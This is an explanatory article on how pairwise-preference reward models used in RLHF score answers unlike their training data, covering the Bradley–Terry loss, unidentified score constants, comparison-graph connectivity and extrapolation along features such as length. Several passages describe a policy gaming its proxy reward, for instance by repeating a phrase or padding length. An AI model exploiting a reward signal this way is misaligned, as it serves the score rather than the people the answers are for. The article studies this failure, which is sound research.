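# How reward models trained on pairwise preferences score answers unlike their training data

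## How does a reward model learn from pairs of answers?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that makes a language model more likely to write high-scoring answers. This stage involves far more answers than people could read, so the reward model scores them instead. It learns to do this from human judgements of a much smaller set of answers, which usually record which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Sometimes another AI model makes these judgements.

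Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied it to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to the wide range of requests that customers were sending to OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Annotators preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. So the scores carry a good deal of information about answers resembling the ones people compared, though not necessarily about other answers.

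### Why annotators compare instead of grading

Nobody has found a formula for a helpful answer, but people can recognise one. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

When annotators grade each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, the steps of the scale have no fixed meaning. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, gives the example of an annotator who gives 4 out of 5 to a sentence that names Paris as the capital of France and mentions the Eiffel Tower. A second annotator could just as reasonably give it a 5. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes a rater who cannot say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two.

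Comparing answers also takes little extra work once an annotator has read the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues showed annotators four answers at a time for that reason. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a full ranking of several answers, which a program can split into pairs, so a ranking of four answers yields six pairs.

A comparison records only that one answer was judged better than the other, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong. Some annotators also rate how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. The labels are also noisy. When Stiennon and colleagues compared their annotators' judgements of summaries with their own, annotators and researchers agreed on 77% of pairs, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%.

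### From one choice to one training step

In *Lecture 2*, Lambert uses the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff", and adds that it is basically just physics. An annotator picks A, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer become one row in the dataset.

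To learn anything from this row, the training procedure needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of getting scores out of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B to p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so it is convenient to write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r. The formula then becomes

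P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B), called the margin, so adding the same constant to both scores has no effect. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

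Training consists of finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair, the quantity to reduce is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

loss = −log σ(margin), with the margin taken as chosen minus rejected.

A few values show how the scale works.

| Margin (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
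|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 5 | over 99% | 0.007 |

Suppose that an untrained reward model gives the Rayleigh answer (A) a score of 0.3 and the vague answer (B) a score of 0.5. The margin is −0.2, the model assigns a probability of 45% to the annotator's choice, and the loss is 0.80. The loss falls as the margin grows, at a rate of 1 − σ(margin), here 0.55, so the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slightly to raise A's score relative to B's. If later steps bring the margin to 0.4, the loss drops to 0.51 and the rate to 0.40. This procedure doesn't specify what either score should be. A could end at 0.6 and B at 0.2, or A at −3.0 and B at −3.4, and the loss would be the same.

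The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived from assumptions about how people choose between answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one such set: every answer has a fixed true utility, each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias and picks whichever answer looks better, and the difference between the biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution across annotators. Real annotators get tired, misread instructions and hold different values, and Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". It has lasted because it turns learning from choices into an ordinary statistical problem, logistic regression on differences between scores.

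### How a text becomes a number

Bradley–Terry scores are more familiar as a way to rank competitors, such as sports teams or the chatbots on public leaderboards. Sun and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which 130 chatbots had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each chatbot on average. That is enough data to estimate each chatbot's score directly. In reward modelling, each answer is a competitor and typically appears in only one comparison. A dataset with N answers then holds N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. A table of separate scores also wouldn't help with new answers.

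A reward model predicts an answer's score from features of the text, much as an analyst might rate a new football team from its players and budget. It cannot look scores up, so even the score it gives an answer from its training data is a prediction.

The features come from a pretrained language model. Such a model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vector at the last token, after the network's final layer, can draw on everything that precedes it, so it serves as a summary of the whole prompt and answer. This is the last hidden state, h. Ordinarily a language model uses it to predict the next token. To build a reward model, developers add a linear head, which is a second list of numbers w of the same length as h, and compute

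r = w·h,

that is, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. In Lambert's account this is the most common design. Stiennon and colleagues began with a language model that they had already trained to write summaries, and gave it a head with random starting values.

In the sky example, the training step adds to w a small multiple of h(A) − h(B), the difference between the vectors for the two answers. (It normally adjusts the layers that produce h as well.) This also changes the score of any third answer whose vector has a nonzero dot product with that difference, although nobody compared that answer with anything. Reward models generalise in this way, and they would be useless without it. The model also gives a score to every possible text, with no value reserved for "unknown". The network computes some h for a recipe, a page of random characters or an answer in a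 language that no annotator could read, and the head multiplies it by w.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. This doesn't change the language model, but in a variant called rejection sampling, developers then train it on the winning answers. For this variant, Lambert suggests generating 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, because the selection is noisy with too few.

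Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers. In this setting that model goes by the name of the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the complete text, and an algorithm (for all three of the early projects above, one called PPO or a close relative of it) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left alone, this process could drag the policy a long way from sensible language. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues the quantity to maximise is

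R = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy writes y in reply to x, π_ref(y|x) the same for the reference policy, and β a number that sets the price of departure. An answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as before costs 2.3β, because the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, measured in nats. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it stops the policy from producing outputs too different from those that the reward model had seen in training.

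Zhao proves that, for any given β, the best policy's probability for each answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores half a point more than another has its relative probability multiplied by e^5, or about 148, even if the half point is the reward model's mistake. Actual training only approximates this ideal, and usually stops well short of it.

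### Answers inside and outside the data

Such mistakes are likely when an answer lies outside the support of the training distribution. Strictly, the support is the set of inputs that the distribution produces with non-zero probability, which includes nearly everything, because a language model gives almost any string of words some minuscule chance. In practice, the word refers to inputs that occur often enough to turn up in the data. An answer outside that set is called off-support, and no training comparison bears directly on its score. The reward model extrapolates to score it, so the result depends on the network's architecture and training, with no label to confirm or correct it.

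Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. If a diagnostic program is moved to a hospital with older patients, for example, it receives a different mix of cases, but a given set of symptoms still points to the same disease. Zhao sees an analogue in RLHF. By the end of reinforcement learning, the policy writes different answers from those collected for the comparisons, though people's opinion of any particular answer may not have changed.

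Researchers distinguish between two rewards. The proxy reward is the learned score that best-of-n or reinforcement learning maximises. The gold reward is a trusted score that researchers use in experiments to represent what people want. Comparing the two shows whether answers still improve as the proxy reward rises. Overoptimization means continuing to push up the proxy reward after the gold reward has stopped rising.

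Developers usually have no gold reward to consult, so they judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy. They set aside some of the preference pairs before training, then count how often the model scores the annotator's chosen answer higher. Guessing would get 50%, and 100% is out of reach for most kinds of question because people disagree so often. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since developers ultimately want a good policy. The held-out pairs also come from the same pool as the training pairs.

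The answers in that pool come from different sources in different studies. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from their current policy, their initial policy, several baseline systems and the Reddit users themselves. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which people compare answers from the latest policy, a new reward model learns from the comparisons, and a new policy learns from the reward model. But most of their comparisons involved models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

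Suppose that during such a run the policy answers the question about the sky by repeating the words "Rayleigh scattering" forty times. No annotator has compared a text like that with anything. The network still computes its h, and the head multiplies it by w to produce a number on the same scale as the score of the sensible answer A. Training used only the differences between the scores of answers that one set of models wrote, but reinforcement learning requires a single score for each answer that a changed model writes. It is not obvious what in the comparisons, if anything, determines that score.

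## What do comparisons leave undetermined?

Labels on other answers cannot by themselves determine the score of a text that repeats "Rayleigh scattering" forty times. This would be true even if annotators judged the same pairs of answers an unlimited number of times and training found scores that fit the results perfectly.

If people prefer one answer to another with probability p, a perfect fit makes the logistic function of the margin equal to p. The margin is then the log-odds of the choice:

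margin = log [p / (1 − p)].

If annotators choose one answer over another 75% of the time, the margin between the two scores is log 3, or 1.10. If they choose it 60% of the time, the margin is 0.41. The labels therefore fix the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would raise the margin of 1.10 to 2.20, and the model would predict 90% where annotators had chosen the answer 75% of the time. Adding 100 to every score, however, would not change any prediction.

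The scale of the reward scores reflects how reliably people pick one answer over another, which need not match how much better that answer is. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in value people would see after careful thought, multiplied by the attention they give to the pair, plus a term for defaults such as a liking for familiar formats. In this model, annotators might split almost evenly between a correct answer and a fluent one with a hidden error. Xing proves that the choices alone cannot distinguish such a pair from two answers of nearly equal value.

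### A free constant for each prompt

Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so a shift in scores that depends only on the prompt x leaves every comparison probability unchanged, as Zhao notes. If r(x, y) fits the data, so does r(x, y) + c(x) for any function c. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0, but they applied the same shift to every prompt, which did not remove the differences in c(x) between prompts. A score of 2 for an answer about history and 1 for a piece of code is therefore no evidence that the history answer is better.

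This freedom does little harm in the usual applications. Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, so adding a constant c(x) to all their scores doesn't affect which one wins. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, adding c(x) multiplies every answer's weight in the ideal policy by the same e^(c(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The constants matter when scores are compared across prompts, for example to discard training examples that score below a fixed value.

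### Four answers and two comparisons

Comparisons can also leave the relative scores of answers to the same prompt undetermined, which is more damaging. Suppose a prompt has four answers, and annotators compare A only with B and C only with D. They prefer A to B 75% of the time and C to D 60% of the time. Setting B's score to 0 fixes the prompt's free constant. To match these rates, A's score must then be 1.10 and C's must be 0.41 higher than D's, but D's can be any number.

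| Score of D (k) | Score of C | Predicted chance that A beats C | Average loss on the two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.59 | 94% | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.41 | 67% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 3.41 | 9% | 0.62 |

The loss is the same in every row, and more labels on these two pairs would not change that. But best-of-n would return A in the first two rows and C in the third.

Suppose now that A and B are sensible explanations of the blue sky, while C repeats "Rayleigh scattering" thirty times and D repeats it forty times. The labels show that people slightly prefer thirty repetitions to forty, but not whether either text deserves a higher score than a sensible explanation.

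The network still produces some value of k. With a linear head, the margin between A and C is w·(h(A) − h(C)), but training constrains w only through its products with h(A) − h(B) and h(C) − h(D). Unless h(A) − h(C) is a linear combination of those two differences, w can change in a way that moves the scores of C and D up or down together without changing either trained margin. The value of k then depends on the starting weights, the vectors from pretraining and the course of training.

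One more comparison would supply an anchor, meaning data or a constraint that fixes what score an input should receive. If people split evenly between B and C, C's score would have to be 0 and D's −0.41. A would then score 1.50 higher than D, which predicts that people would prefer A 82% of the time, although nobody had compared the two. This prediction relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons.

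### The comparison graph

The same reasoning applies to any number of answers. In a comparison graph, each answer is a dot, and a line joins every two answers that someone compared. Each connected group of dots has its own free constant. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, state that "no amount of data" can rank a member of one group against a member of another if no line joins the two groups.

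Preference datasets consist almost entirely of separate groups of answers, with no comparisons between groups. Answers to different prompts are never compared, and where each answer appears in only one comparison, every pair is its own group. The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected link several answers to the same prompt, but those groups are still tiny. If a reward model stored a separate score for each answer, nearly all of its rankings would be arbitrary.

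Reward models can rank answers that no comparisons link, because they score features of the text that the answers share. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn how strong each preference is, points to a limit on this. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no grounds for scoring a poem against a piece of code.

### When no finite fit exists

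Even within a connected group, the best-fitting scores may not be finite. If annotators compare A with B many times and always choose A, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the two scores grows, and never reaches a minimum. If B won even once, the best margin would be finite. With one win for B in 100 judgements, it would be log 99, or about 4.60, because widening the margin further would raise the loss on that one judgement by more than it lowered the loss on the other 99.

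Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 proved that a unique finite fit exists exactly when, for every way of dividing the answers into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from winner to loser for each judgement, there must be a path along the arrows from every answer to every other. Three answers that have each won once and lost once, in a circle, meet this condition, and all three get the same score. The condition fails if an answer has never lost, and Bong and Rinaldo point out that the best-fitting score for such an answer is plus infinity. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the same failure in terms of probabilities: the model estimates some of them as exactly 0 or 1.

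A connected graph in which each compared pair has gone both ways at least once is enough to meet the condition. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability of this outcome:

1 − n(n − 1) [κ / (1 + κ)]^L,

where n is the number of answers, κ is the ratio of the largest Bradley–Terry strength to the smallest, and L is the smallest number of judgements on any compared pair. With ten answers and a ratio of 3, thirty judgements per pair make the probability at least 98%.

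Reward-model data usually contain one judgement per pair, so a pair cannot have conflicting labels. As *ResponseRank* observes, each label then looks like a certainty, and an unconstrained fit could push the score margins towards infinity. The network limits this to some extent, because it cannot easily give a pair a huge margin when very similar pairs have the opposite label. How far the margins grow depends on the training procedure.

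### How well the data connect to the test

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the usual loss recovers without assuming that people really choose according to Bradley–Terry scores. They start from a distribution that generates a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For each pair that this distribution can produce, there is some true probability that the first answer is the one chosen. Apart from constants that training cannot affect, the expected loss equals

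the average, over compared pairs, of KL(true probability ‖ predicted probability).

Here the KL divergence measures the mismatch between two probabilities for a single yes-or-no choice, and it is zero only when they agree. Training is therefore a projection onto the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones. Each pair's weight is proportional to how often it occurs in the data, so a pair that never occurs has zero weight.

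Their recovery guarantee has the same limit. If the true preferences fit the Bradley–Terry form and training reaches the lowest possible loss, the predicted probabilities are correct for "almost every" compared pair, which means that any exceptions have a total probability of zero. The guarantee does not cover pairs that the data distribution cannot produce.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a case where the formula for the score shows this gap. Suppose one process generates the chosen answers and another independently generates the rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry form then holds exactly, and an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first process to its probability under the second, plus the free constant. If neither process ever produces an answer, that ratio is zero divided by zero, so the formula leaves the answer's score undefined.

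Most test answers will not be identical to training answers, so a useful guarantee has to cover pairs that nobody compared. Pukdee and colleagues obtain one through a quantity they call connectivity. Take any two scoring functions, f and g, that the reward model could represent. Measure how much their margins differ on the training pairs, and divide by how much f − g varies across test answers to the same prompt. Connectivity is the lowest value that this ratio can take:

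λ = inf over f, g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_test(f − g),

where Δf is the margin under f, E_train is the average over training pairs and Var_test is the variance within a prompt, averaged over test prompts. When λ is small, two reward models can agree almost perfectly on the training pairs and still disagree widely on the test answers.

In the example with four answers, let f be the scores with k = 0 and g the scores with k = 3. Their margins on A–B and C–D are identical, so the numerator is zero. The difference f − g is 0 for A and B and −3 for C and D, so the denominator is positive and λ is zero. If the model stores a separate score for each answer, and every answer is equally likely in the test, λ is zero exactly when the comparison graph is disconnected. For a linear head on fixed vectors, λ is zero when test answers to the same prompt differ along some direction in which no two compared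 answers differed.

The error bound of Pukdee and colleagues says that, with high probability,

average squared error of test margins ≤ constant × (1/λ) × (complexity + M √(log(2/δ) / n)).

Here n is the number of comparisons, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and M depends on the range of the scores. The complexity term measures how flexible the class of scoring functions is, and it normally shrinks as n grows. Cutting the connectivity to a tenth makes the bound ten times as large. If the connectivity is zero, there is no bound for any n.

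The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true scores and that all scores stay between −B and B. Its bound is very loose for large B. If scores range from −5 to 5, for example, one factor in the constant is about 22,000. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how errors depend on the data than for estimating their size. It also describes the worst case. Low connectivity means that some scoring functions would be hard to learn, but the true one may not be among them.

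In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how strongly the rejected items were biased towards low or high scores. Connectivity ranged from 0.006 to about 4 and was lowest at the two extremes. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the true margins, because an error reverses the order of two answers only if it is larger than the true margin between them.

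Widening the margin between paired answers can narrow the range of comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines this conflict in datasets where a developer samples N answers and pairs the best with another answer. Raising N widens the margins, but the effect on the comparisons depends on how the rejected answer is chosen. If it comes independently from the original model, the comparison graph approaches a star with the best answer at its centre. If it is the worst of a separate batch of N, the graph shrinks towards a single line between the best and worst possible answers, leaving almost no data about those in the middle. In simulations, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. In a test with real prompts and a Llama model, the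 smaller N caught up with the larger one but did not overtake it.

### Four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on public preference data. They trained a linear head on fixed vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from one dataset at a time. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP comes from Reddit discussions, and UltraFeedback covers a broad range of instructions. The test pairs always came from UltraFeedback, and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, labelled them.

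| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Neither margin nor connectivity alone explains how the datasets rank. SHP has the smallest margins, but it does better than both safety datasets, and its connectivity is several times theirs. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and it does better. PKU-SafeRLHF also does slightly better than HH-RLHF, although it is lower on both measures.

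Four datasets are too few to establish much, and there are other explanations. Different people and systems labelled the training sets, so some of the errors may be disagreements with the Skywork model about what makes a good answer. The connectivity figures are also more useful for comparing datasets than for deciding whether any one of them covers enough. Identical training and test distributions would have a connectivity of 1 under the definition used for this test, but UltraFeedback scores 0.0009 against its own test set. This is probably because the calculation uses a limited sample of pairs to find the worst of thousands of directions.

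### Scores that depend on which answers were sampled

The four-answer example assumed that some set of scores reproduces people's preferences exactly. Xing shows that, in a connected graph, such scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop, a condition that real preferences may not meet. For example, if the log-odds of preferring A to B are 1.1 and those of preferring B to C are 0.4, the condition requires the log-odds of preferring A to C to be 1.5.

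When no set of scores can reproduce all the preferences, even the compared pairs have no single correct set of margins. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting scores then depend on the distribution of the sampled answers, even with unlimited labels. These scores correctly predict each answer's average win rate against the sampled answers, but may be wrong about individual pairs. An answer's rank therefore depends on which answers it is compared with.

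In a three-answer example from Xing, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. A beats both other answers, but B beats C by a much wider margin than A does. If all three answers are equally common in the sample, the best-fitting scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. If C makes up only 10% of the sample and A and B 45% each, the best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for A and 0.92 for B, so the model ranks A first, even though people's preferences are the same.

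Reinforcement learning changes how often a policy gives each answer. The scores that best fit the reference policy's answers may therefore not best fit the trained policy's, even if both policies give the same set of answers.

The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Xing tested the loop condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of two chatbots. In 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots, the part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but it reduced the predictive information from the best scores by only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The test also compared whole chatbots across many prompts, so it may have missed larger conflicts between individual answers.

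A different setting produced a much larger distortion. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, trained a language model to predict what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube. A truthful judge then compared pairs of possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what had happened. An outcome that never occurs can win if the other outcome is even further from what happened. Bradley–Terry training on these labels moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated variants of the situation. More comparisons did not remove this distortion. Shi and colleagues applied the loss directly to the model's probabilities, without a separate reward model. They could predict the distorted probabilities before training from the true outcome frequencies,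 the judge's rule and how they sampled the pairs.

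## How far can a score climb along a feature that was only weakly predictive?

A reward model scores unfamiliar answers using features it learned from familiar ones. Some of these features have no natural upper limit, so an answer can be longer than any in the training data, or praise the user more. If answers with more of such a feature won slightly more often in the training comparisons, the score may keep rising well beyond the range those comparisons covered. Researchers have studied length more than any other such feature, and it is easy to measure.

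### A worked example

Suppose training answers run from 100 to 300 tokens. In every pair, one answer is 100 tokens longer than the other, and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. Length therefore predicts their choices only slightly better than chance. A reward model whose score is linear in length matches this win rate with a slope of log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405 points per 100 tokens.

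Suppose also that correctness is worth 2 points, so that annotators choose a correct answer over an incorrect one of the same length 88% of the time. The fitted model then makes these predictions:

| Extra tokens in the longer answer | Points from length | Chance that the longer answer wins, both correct | Chance that it wins, only the shorter one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 60% | 17% |
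| 200 | 0.81 | 69% | 23% |
| 500 | 2.03 | 88% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 4.05 | 98% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 8.11 | 99.97% | 99.8% |

Annotators only compared answers that differed by at most 200 tokens, a gap too small for length to outweigh correctness. Length starts to outweigh correctness at a gap of about 500 tokens. At a gap of 2,000, the model predicts a near-certain win for the longer answer, whether or not it is correct, because each extra 100 tokens multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5. Twenty such steps turn even odds into odds of about 3,300 to 1.

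A weaker feature would cause the same problem, but at more extreme values. If the longer answer won 52% of the time, the slope would be 0.08 points per 100 tokens, and about 2,500 extra tokens would cancel out correctness. Even a feature that had no influence on annotators would usually get some slope by chance. With 10,000 pairs, the typical sampling error in the slope is about 0.02 points per 100 tokens.

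Other curves also fit the training data as well as the straight line does. Perhaps people like more detail up to 300 tokens and then find it tedious, so that the true value peaks at 300 and falls by 0.405 for every 100 tokens after that. Every training pair would have the same win rate under this curve, but people would choose a 300-token answer over a 2,300-token one 99.97% of the time, the reverse of the model's prediction. A few comparisons involving longer answers could be enough to distinguish the two curves, but collecting more comparisons between 100 and 300 tokens would not help.

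### Why simple networks continue in a straight line

A neural network can learn a curve where it has data, so it need not behave like this linear model. Its behavior outside the training data depends on its architecture. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As an input moves away from the data in a straight line, each unit switches on or off only a limited number of times. After the last switch, every unit's output changes at a constant rate, so the network's output does too.

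Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved this for ReLU networks of any depth, whatever weights training produces. They also proved that the output of a network of tanh units, which level off for large inputs, approaches a constant. The general shape of the output far from the data therefore depends on the type of unit, not on the true function.

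This would matter little if the straight stretch began only at absurdly distant inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, examined how soon it begins. Their theorem concerns a network f and an input that travels in a direction v from the origin, reaching the point tv. If the input then takes a further step of size s in the same direction,

f(tv + sv) − f(tv) → β·s as t → ∞,

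where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. To bring the network's slope within ε of β, t needs to be of order 1/ε.

The proof requires a two-layer network trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, a mathematically tractable idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitesimal steps. Reward models meet none of these conditions. However, Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary ReLU networks with various depths, widths and learning rates. Just outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the networks' outputs along each direction.

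The theorem does not require the slope to be positive, so a score could also fall or stay flat. In the toy problems in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), standard networks typically continued the trend they had learned near the edge of the data. A reward model that did the same would keep rewarding length if longer answers were still winning at 300 tokens.

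Straight-line extrapolation is correct if the true function is linear, but the network must still learn that function from data that cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues found that their networks recovered a linear function when the training inputs varied in every direction around the origin, but often failed when one coordinate was constant or always had the same sign. They connect this to spurious correlations, such as a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Similarly, if nearly all the long answers in a preference dataset are also careful, there are few long, careless answers from which to tell whether annotators liked length or care.

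Language models mostly use smoother units than ReLU, such as GELU. A single GELU unit grows roughly in proportion to its input on one side and fades to zero on the other. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that a GELU network usually diverges in both directions, because training produces some units that grow to the right and others that grow to the left. They trained a 64-unit GELU network to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. Far outside that range, its output rose by 5.50 per unit of distance to the right and 5.93 to the left. Of 15 networks they trained with different widths and random starts, 14 diverged on both sides. The exception had no units that grew to the left, so its output levelled off there.

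### A ceiling far above the usual scores

Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim to networks with no normalisation layers and no built-in limit on their output. Modern language models do contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size. One version, layer norm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling every entry leaves the result unchanged.

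Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide network, trained to convergence, changes how the network extrapolates. Without layer norm, some training sets make the output, averaged over random starting weights, grow without limit, but with it that average stays within a finite bound for every training set and every input. In their toy problems, the outputs of small networks with layer norm levelled off soon after leaving the data, while the outputs of those without it continued in a straight line.

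For a reward model with a normalisation layer just before the head, the bound takes one line to derive. The score is the dot product of the head w and the last hidden state h, so

|r| = |w·h| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h‖,

where ‖ ‖ denotes the length, or norm, of a vector. The normalisation layer limits ‖h‖ for every possible text, and w is fixed once training ends. It is therefore wrong to say that the score of such a model can rise without bound.

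The bound is too high to offer much protection, though. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured a head norm near 1 and a hidden-state norm near 180 in a reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B. They did not calculate a ceiling, but multiplying the two norms gives about 180. When they trained a policy against this model, its scores ran from about 1 to 3, less than 2% of that ceiling. At the slope in the worked example, a score starting from 0 would need about 44,000 extra tokens to reach 180. A Llama model of similar size had a hidden-state norm of about 92, which would roughly halve both the ceiling and the number of tokens needed to reach it.

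This calculation is rough. The norms come from ordinary answers, and an unusual text might have a somewhat larger norm. But a score of 180 would require a text whose h points in exactly the same direction as w, and there may be no such text. The highest score a text can get is probably well below the ceiling, but the norms aren't enough to calculate it.

The training data also don't determine the upper limit on the score. Ziomek and colleagues construct a set of networks with layer norm that all fit the same data perfectly, yet no single limit holds for all their outputs. Their guarantee therefore depends on how training selects one of the many networks that fit.

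They also point out that a bounded prediction can still be wrong. If the points from length levelled off at 3 in the worked example, a long incorrect answer could still outscore a short correct one, because correctness is worth only 2. But levelling off often reduces errors. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of small proteins and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer norm explained 50% of the variance in the larger proteins, against 31% for a network without it. The two kinds did about equally well on small proteins.

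### Longer text is not a longer vector

The theorems on linear extrapolation describe an input vector multiplied by larger and larger numbers, but text does not grow this way. A longer answer contains more tokens from the same vocabulary, and a transformer combines information from them by taking weighted averages. The score is exactly linear in h, but nobody has proved how h changes as a text grows.

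A feature that tracks length could therefore rise steadily in h, level off after a few hundred tokens, or start to fall. It could also change abruptly when the text crosses some threshold, and researchers looking for high-scoring gibberish have recorded a sudden jump in score. The straight line in the worked example is one of these possibilities, and the others are no more trustworthy because the labels don't determine them either.

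Some experiments suggest that a neural network's outputs usually become less extreme on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models, including a transformer that read Amazon reviews, on eight datasets. As the test inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data, the predictions generally moved towards a constant, close to the single prediction that would have minimised the training loss if the network had ignored its input. Kang and colleagues attribute this to weaker signals in the later layers, which make the output depend on terms that the input does not affect.

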